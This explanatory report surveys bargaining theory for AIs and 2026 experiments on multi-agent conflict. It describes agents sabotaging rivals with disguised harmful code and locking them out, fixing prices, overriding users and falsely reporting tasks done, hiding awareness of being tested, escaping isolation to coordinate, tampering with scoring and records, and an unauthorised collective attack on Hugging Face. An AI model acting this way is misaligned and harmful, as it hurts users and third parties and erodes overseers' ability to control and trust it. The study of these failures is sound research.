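Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments give their commissions a new instruction, which applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Under it, the commissions must not raise armies, and they must treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But when they would have gone to war, two leaders now argue in the desert, and each country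 actually gets 1 instead of −3.

In one equilibrium of this game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and the new instruction raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can see that they benefit without knowing these odds, but they have to assume that the commissions will play two games with the same structure in the same way.

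A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, describes it in a research agenda. Suppose B might threaten to wreck A's data centre unless A pays. A builds a successor that cares about a worthless file slightly more than about the data centre, and lets B verify this. B is now better off threatening the file, because the successor is at least as likely to pay and deleting a file is easier than attacking a data centre. If the successor refuses to pay and B carries out the threat, A's data centre survives. B loses no bargaining power, so it has no reason to object.

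Sometimes only one side has to change its behaviour. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, so the other wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner can bind it not to steal, the second can stop guarding. The owner also adjusts the first robot's goals so that their remaining disagreement, about which project to work on, has the same structure as before.

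AIs could also write a fallback into their programs, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* calls renegotiation. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Neither lowers its demand, but each adds a clause that applies only if the other's program has one too. Under this clause, if their demands clash, both will try to seize control, but without doomsday devices. They could go further and agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

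Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a way for players to sell the risk of a clash to an investor. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and the drivers' payoffs total 6 in every other outcome. The drivers agree that whenever their choices would lead to a crash, they will both swerve and together pay the investor 24, the difference between 6 and their combined loss of 18. Each driver still ends up with −9, so their incentives don't change, but the investor receives the value that the crash would have destroyed. If each driver independently holds course one time in six, the investor can expect to receive 24/36, or about 0.67, on average and should be willing to pay the drivers up to that amount in advance.

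These schemes have their own bargaining problem, because there may be several safe improvements and each side may prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing side payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable but tended to make choosing among them harder.

Agents could also demand more once they know that a clash would be less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept such a scheme only if the other side's demands don't rise as a result. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that AIs or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the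 AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

### How transparent agents can still fight

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how two AIs could fight even though every commitment is credible and neither has private information in Fearon's sense. In the first of two phases, each AI can commit to a program that sets its rules for the coming negotiation, find out what the other has done, or wait and prepare. This phase ends when each knows exactly which program the other has committed to. In the second phase, each program makes its demand. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. If one AI has locked in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, bargaining fails and each follows its plan for that case, which may be war.

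To see why sensible agents might do this, suppose the resource is worth 100, each side would win a war half the time, and each side loses 30 by fighting. War is worth 20 to each. A binds itself to accept no less than 50, hoping to deter B from asking for more. B has to choose its own program before it learns of A's commitment. If B demands 50, it will get 50. If it demands 70, it will get 70 if A is flexible, but only 20 if A has committed. Demanding 70 is better on average if B thinks A is more than 60% likely to be flexible. If B demands 70 and A has committed, the two read each other's programs, see that war is coming, and fight.

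B would have demanded 50 if it had correctly predicted A's program. Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents predict each other correctly, and DiGiovanni thinks dropping this assumption is one of the most important steps towards a good theory of AI bargaining. Dropping it is reasonable for AIs with different designs that have never met.

A could avoid this war with a program that gives way whenever B has already committed to a higher demand. But B could then exploit A's flexibility by simulating A's program, or proving what it will do, for a range of demands and choosing the highest one that A accepts. In the example, a program that accepts anything better than war will accept 21, so B can take 79. DiGiovanni describes one such exploitative program, which demands everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually yield, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights if refused.

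An AI whose code others can read can benefit from being stubborn as well as from being honest. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. If its rivals can simulate it, an AI has a reason to become a program that never yields, and two such programs may be unable to reach a deal.

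An AI also has a reason to commit early, because a rival that sees the commitment in time will have to adapt to it. But verification takes time, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, so two AIs that race to commit may both lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

An AI might respond by refusing to find out what its rival has committed to. DiGiovanni describes an agent that wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, its rival may commit to a high demand to influence it. If the agent visibly cuts off its means of learning about this commitment, the rival has less to gain from committing early. But the rival may do the same, and then each will choose its program without knowing what the other has done.

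### Programs that behave unexpectedly

Designers may also misjudge what their own programs will do. Critch and colleagues compare a strict program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, with a lenient one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The strict program is FairBot with a limit on proof length. The lenient one looks friendlier, and it never exploits another program.

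If the limit is high enough, two strict programs cooperate and two lenient programs defect, because in each case the prediction is self-fulfilling. A proof of cooperation makes the strict programs cooperate, and a proof of defection makes the lenient programs defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two strict programs would do, around 95% wrongly expected them to defect.

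A lenient program's behavior also depends on how much computation it has. If it can check only proofs of up to 10 characters, it will cooperate with a program that always defects, because no proof that the other program will defect is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. More computation therefore protects a lenient program from one that always defects, but it can also stop two lenient programs from cooperating with each other. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt strict policies before becoming more transparent.

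They could not prove what happens when a strict program meets a lenient one, though they conjecture that the strict program exploits the lenient one. These programs are only a few lines long, so predicting how two large AI systems will interact should be much harder, even if both can be fully inspected.

### Verifying a neural network

The programs in these theorems have readable rules. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model will keep a promise. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks as incomprehensible to other agents for this reason. It adds that, by Rice's theorem in computer science, no general method can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular programs, especially ones designed to be easy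 to check.

A certificate from secure hardware could show B which model A is running, but B would still need to know how that model will behave when it has a chance to cheat. Cooperation doesn't require certainty about this. Suppose each of two programs will cooperate with a probability of at least 95% if it proves that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Critch and colleagues prove that both will then cooperate at least 90% of the time. But each program still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model in an open-ended negotiation.

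Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through ordinary code instead. A language model reads the opponent's code, judges what it will do, and writes code in response. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. The model does not prove that its judgement is correct, so code written to mislead it might succeed. The promise is also binding only if the model that wrote the code cannot replace it or act outside it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also objects that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their code at all.

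### What models do with contracts

Current agents can more easily use an outside enforcer. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise, it scores nothing.

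In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They can only promise to use their own chips for a later step by the other player, and they are free to break that promise. Of the 80 boards, both players could finish alone on 20, neither could on 20, and only the red player could on 40. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open-weight models, and each played against a copy of itself. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

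Without contracts, players failed to cover 32% of the steps they had promised to, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, the smaller of two models from Alibaba. Differences this large make the average a poor measure of how trustworthy language models are in general.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into code listing which player would pay for which squares. The game made these payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model decided before each move whether the agreement covered it.

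Contracts written in code raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language.

The ordinary-language agreements covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 1.3 per player, but each player needed help with two, so the players still had to trade during the game. Those with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many further deals, and they often turned deals down, saying they already had a contract. Because their agreements were too narrow, they ended up worse off than with no agreement.

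In both versions, the game's software made the promises binding. The results are therefore evidence about how AIs would use a reliable court, but they don't show that AIs could bind themselves without one. Commercial agents trading on a shared platform could have such a court today, while two rival superintelligences might have none.

Contracts also changed who gained. On boards where only the red player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to red's, despite its stronger position. In a third version, players negotiated over shares of their finishing points instead of squares, and the agreements became much more lopsided. On 39% of these unequal boards, only one player would receive anything from the other. Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

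## Do today's AI agents cooperate or fight when their goals clash?

The players in CT-Bench could leave enforcement to the game's software, but most agents that encounter each other today have no such system. In 2026, several research groups tested what agents do when one can succeed only at another's expense. Their behavior varies a great deal with the model and the setting. Agents have sabotaged each other, agreed to truces, fixed prices and, in simulated crises, used nuclear weapons.

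### Three agents and one backend

The most direct test is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Three instances of one Claude model had to rewrite the same server software, or backend, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). None of the instances knew about the others at first. Each had its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

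With every model tested, the agents quickly took each other for saboteurs and retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept finding and shutting down rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's.

The agents misread each other's motives, since each was only following its instructions. This should be easier to resolve than the private information problem in Fearon's model, where a weak side gains by pretending to be strong. Here, no agent had much to gain from hiding its instructions, and stating them plainly could show the others that they were dealing with a mix-up rather than an attack.

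Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all the agents agreed on a way to resolve the dispute. In the fourth kind, the dispute was never settled.

Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or didn't settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 had by far the most peaceful endings, with truces in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120).

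In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead compared how well the application performed in each language and agreed to keep the best performer. The backend was an indivisible prize, and this contest served the same purpose as a lottery. Powell objected to lotteries because the loser may prefer to fight once it knows the result. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded when they lost, although nothing bound them to accept the result.

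The contest wasn't neutral, though. The agent that proposed it was working on the Rust version and had judged that Rust would probably win. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique of the experiments, points out that two of the three users then didn't get what they had asked for and that no person had approved the change. The truces that ended with a request for human help avoided this problem.

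### Ability and willingness to settle

The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces, so Mythos 5's agents behaved less peacefully than the figure suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these episodes there were.

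Each agent had full administrative control of the shared machine. This gave a large advantage to whichever agent struck first, because it could leave its rivals unable to retaliate, like the gunslinger in Fearon's example. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the software unusable.

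Some of the agents gave up a victory they had already won, though an agent that cared only about its assigned language would have had no reason to. Bargaining strength therefore can't explain those truces. A likelier explanation is that training had given the model other aims, such as avoiding harm to colleagues or doing what the software's owner would want. If so, these truces are weak evidence of how systems without such aims would behave.

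Anthropic concludes that an agent's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its willingness to settle, and that more capable models may turn to force sooner. It suspects that, to settle, an agent has to consider what the others want and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It suspects the agent also needs the judgement to stop and ask a person when its instructions are ambiguous. Training for this is awkward because developers also want agents that overcome obstacles without help.

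The rankings give this conclusion some support. Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less powerful line of models than Mythos, had the second-highest rate of truces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does, and that it sometimes represents these actions internally as transgressions while taking them.

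Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, settled most often, while the oldest models did worst. All the models came from one company, which changed its training between releases. With so few models, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from greater ability and how much from training that encouraged cooperation.

### Prices, defections and queues

The fight over the backend counts as a conflict because the sabotage wasted all three agents' time, when they could have asked the owner to choose at the start. Anthropic's other experiments produced different kinds of failure.

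In one, three to eight agents sold the same product. They paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and three sellers all charge 16. They share the customers and earn 6 on each sale. If one drops its price to 15.99, it gets all the customers, so the others have to follow. Without collusion, sellers should keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10.

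When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The agents reasoned as the optimistic answer predicts, but their customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

Without the private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because fierce competition would also lead to identical prices. The sign of collusion is a price well above wholesale, and Anthropic doesn't report how large the markup was.

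Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a report on models running simulated businesses, describes similar behaviour. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also dealt with other agents much more, which may explain some of the difference. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards, so the model that was best at ending the fight over the backend may also be unusually ready to fix prices. Ending a fight and fixing prices both involve noticing what rivals want and proposing a deal.

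In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at once. This was both a conflict, since every player would have done better if all had cooperated, and a correlated failure. Similarity helps agents cooperate only if they also reason that their choices are linked and act on it, as Hofstadter's superrationality requires.

Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Many of the requests must have been repeated attempts to submit the same jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that millions of jobs failed, but the requests used up capacity that the jobs needed.

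This was mainly miscoordination, because the agents could have got more jobs through by taking turns. If there was too little bandwidth for everyone's jobs, it was also a conflict, since each agent had a reason to push ahead of the rest. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. As the pricing agents show, agents could also use such a channel to agree on a price.

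### Agents that serve different people

Anthropic's researchers deliberately created the clash over the backend. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary situations, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments with simulated users. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

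Some of the agents' failures were miscoordination, such as teams stalling as they grew. Others were closer to conflict, because agents overrode other users' requests. Agents also made claims about other people without evidence. How often this happened varied considerably by model and environment.

Two simple remedies worked, and neither requires smarter agents or binding promises. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. For group orders, stopping an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again, so at least some of the failures came from agents not reading each other's messages.

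In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents in a less controlled setting in February 2026. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four agents used the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

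The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, gave away sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

In one case, an agent called Ash faced competing claims from its owner and another researcher. The researcher asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking the researcher to confirm, it reset its email program. Ash lost access to its mail, which left its owner without a working email account, and it didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

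The abstract of *Agents of Chaos* lists no battles between agents like the one over the backend, even though two of the agents ran on Opus 4.6, which had fought hard in that battle. The researchers hadn't given these agents opposing goals, and people started most of the agents' activity. When Shapira and colleagues told agents to act on their own, the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. The model's behaviour therefore depended heavily on whether it had a fixed goal and an obstacle in its way. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how common each one is.

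### Simulated societies and nuclear crises

Scarcity can also change how the same model behaves. In one simulated society, agents used up energy and died when they ran out. They could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack each other. Agents shared and reproduced when resources were plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked other agents at rates above 80%. When completing a task meant risking death, the share of agents that complied fell from 100% to 33%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old.

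These agents were fighting over survival, so there may have been no division that kept all of them alive. Fearon accepts that fighting over this kind of indivisible prize can be rational. The result is weak evidence of how agents would behave in disputes where both sides could accept a compromise.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, in a setting with plenty of room for compromise. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

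On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do, and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

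The table shows each model's wins against the other two and the share of all its games in which it crossed the threshold for using tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

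The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two were accidents, in which the simulation raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks where Payne could see the opponent's response, only 25% led the opponent to de-escalate.

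Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the final turn against an opponent that had learned to expect bluffing. This fits Chupilkin's finding that models always went to war when they knew which round would be the last. Payne cautions that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

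When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. At moderate levels of escalation, it 70% of the time went further than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of its past behaviour but failed to adapt. As Fearon's analysis implies, an announcement that can be broken without penalty is a poor guide to what a rival will do.

The games between copies are evidence against the idea that identical systems will get along. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. Each copy played to win for its own side, as a chess program does when it plays against itself.

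Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design could also explain their behavior. Every game ended with a winner, decided by knockout or by the final balance. For a player that cares only about winning, the opponent's gain is its own loss, so no deal can benefit both sides. Some scenarios also described the moment as an opportunity that might not return, and the models learned that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. A person given the same role might also have refused to concede.

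How peacefully a model behaves depends heavily on the setting. In Chupilkin's game, Claude Sonnet was far more peaceful than GPT-5, but in Payne's, Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the nuclear threshold more often than GPT-5.2. Payne also cites an earlier tournament, run with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, even when opponents took advantage of them. The studies used different model versions, but no company's models were consistently the peaceful ones.

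### What can these tests predict about stronger systems?

None of the studies shows how often agents will fight in real use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the backend experiment combined contradictory tasks with full administrative control, and describes this combination as likely to be rare. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but didn't describe the case.

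There is better evidence that the milder failures occur outside experiments. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) considers five classic problems of collective action: overuse of a shared resource, proliferating rules, failures to coordinate, information cascades (where each member copies the others) and free riding. Anthropic has seen four of the five in its own internal teams of agents, which range from a few agents to thousands. These problems can arise even among agents with a shared goal, so they are evidence of miscoordination more than of conflict.

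The length of the tests also matters. In four hours, agents have time to fight over a server but little chance to build a reputation or suffer later for what they did. Longer dealings might make them more cooperative, as repetition can in the prisoner's dilemma, but might also give them time to arrange better cartels or prepare an attack that leaves the other side unable to respond.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 considers whether it is being tested somewhat more often than many recent Claude models do, and doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning. A model that thinks somebody is grading it might apologise and call a truce because it expects graders to like that. The 98% figure would then overstate how peaceful the model is elsewhere. Anthropic found no significant effect of reasoning about graders on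 the model's more serious safety traits, but that finding doesn't specifically cover disputes between agents.

Suspecting that a scenario isn't real can also make a model more aggressive, since a model that believes it is playing a game has little reason to avoid simulated nuclear war. That belief can be dangerous when it is wrong. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

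These experiments don't test the best argument for peace between advanced AIs, which is that they could inspect each other and make binding commitments. The agents in the backend experiment could send messages and read files, but they couldn't verify what another agent would do next. The agents that fought over the backend were also copies of one model, which should have made it unusually easy for them to understand each other. An experiment that gave agents a way to prove their intentions would test the argument more directly, especially if the agents came from different companies and ran on differently trained models.

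## What happened when 1,200 isolated AI agents found one another?

In those experiments, researchers had brought the agents together. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test that was supposed to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within days they had coordinators, rules and recruiters, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

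The most detailed account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by researchers outside the company. It is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

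### From impossible tasks to a joint attack

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the puzzles are impossible because the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the puzzles had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the puzzles agents discussed with each other.

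The agents ran on separate virtual machines but installed software from one shared repository, where they could see traces of each other's downloads. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its puzzle was impossible asked for help in the name of a folder it created in the repository. Other agents replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

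Agents had done something similar during training in May, when some began leaving each other notes in the repository. OpenAI erased these notes as a side effect of rebuilding the repository after an outage in early July. Agents were communicating again less than a day after testing resumed.

Within an hour of the first message on the new board, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any puzzle, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

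This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. They got in with login details that people had left exposed online and with previously unknown software flaws. On 11 July, after one agent showed that the attack worked, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. Early the next day, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and a week later OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

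### How the agents organised themselves

Unlike the three copies of Claude that fought over a backend, the agents on the message board could all succeed at once, and a reliable way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. About 95% of the agents involved were also instances of one unreleased research model, while the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents' similarity may explain why they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense.

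Each agent could still have used others' discoveries without contributing any, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free riding. Most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

Agents chose names, often based on their puzzles, and put them in their messages so that others could reply. Agents with the same puzzle formed teams. As the board became crowded, one agent set up a folder as a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea a few hours later, and this time others copied it.

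The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a newcomer announced that it had the same puzzle and a much larger budget, which would let it run much longer. PHASEONE10841 sent the newcomer its notes so that it could take over the research.

The successor became the board's most important coordinator. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. Most were for three projects: replacing the impossible programs with easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. The agents that received these assignments often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

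The group also developed rules for shared resources. Some resources had an owner that decided who could use them. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner didn't respond. Another member had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the member.

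Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes. They had nothing like the binding contracts in CT-Bench. Wijk and colleagues describe agents complaining about broken holds but don't mention any penalty for breaking one.

### Disputes and impersonation

The rules sometimes failed. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its HOLD, so a job it had planned would now run the wrong code. It suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious, and decided to restore the files and post a VETO. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent complained that another agent's programs were blocking its team's queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. A different agent noticed many others breaking a hold but decided to keep to it.

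Vetoes worked only if agents had time to use them. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless another agent objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. No agent answered in time, so it went ahead.

These disputes were mostly miscoordination between agents that wanted the same outcome but got in each other's way. But anyone could post under any name, which made the rules unreliable even among agents that meant to follow them. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action the other hadn't ordered.

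Within about an hour, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. An agent published one key and kept a matching key secret. It signed each message with the secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the published key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not that this agent was the original owner of the name or would keep a promise. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

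### Why agents gave up their own chances

Some of the group's research required agents to risk failing their own tasks. The agents wanted to watch the scorer at work, but an agent shuts down once it submits its answer. Agent 49903 proposed a tripwire, a small program that would send a message to the board when the scorer opened the answer file. The agent that set the tripwire would never see the result, and a mistake could break the scorer and make that agent fail its task.

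The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments. A dozen or more agents helped one recruit, whose tripwire revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. Other experiments ended badly. One agent volunteered to try to make its virtual machine reset and never reported back. Other agents on the board then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

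Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to shut down the program it was supposed to break into, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If the plan failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. When it asked for two more hours, a recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against wasting its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It apparently agreed, though Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that it carried out the plan.

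The argument that a recruit had nothing to lose relied on a common belief on the board that the scorer would fail any agent whose transcript showed it had seen the calculated flag. Agents who had seen it called themselves "poisoned." One agent that considered itself poisoned still had a very large budget left, but it agreed to a tripwire experiment after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

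Such an agent estimated that it was giving up very little, so its choice is weak evidence of altruism. The estimate was wrong, because a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The group shared this mistake, and nobody corrected it on the board.

Agent 49903 behaved differently when its own success was at stake. It had planned an ambitious tripwire of its own, but estimated that the trick it wanted to test would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. It deleted the tripwire minutes before submitting its answer.

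Smaller acts are better evidence of altruism. Agents spent time on other agents' puzzles and sometimes wrote that the work wouldn't help with their own puzzles. They rarely traded help explicitly.

### Reasons, doubts and silence

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Many agents gave more than one reason.

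| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
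| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

Nearly all of them hoped to learn something that could help with their own tasks. The same information would have helped everyone else, so we can't tell from these figures how many would have joined purely for the group's sake. Many also had no clear idea of how the attack would help. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that even if it found nothing for its own puzzle, it could use its large budget to help the others.

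Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part. One judged another agent's activity to be malicious and decided to keep away. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the login details it had obtained. Most carried on, and one explained why: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

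The group could enforce an ethical limit when an agent asked for a ruling. One agent had gained access to somebody's email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the board to approve or veto this. An agent called 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. But the veto didn't stop the rest of the attack, and 38148c was also the name of the agent that had found the Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's servers.

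Approval from the group could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't allow it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

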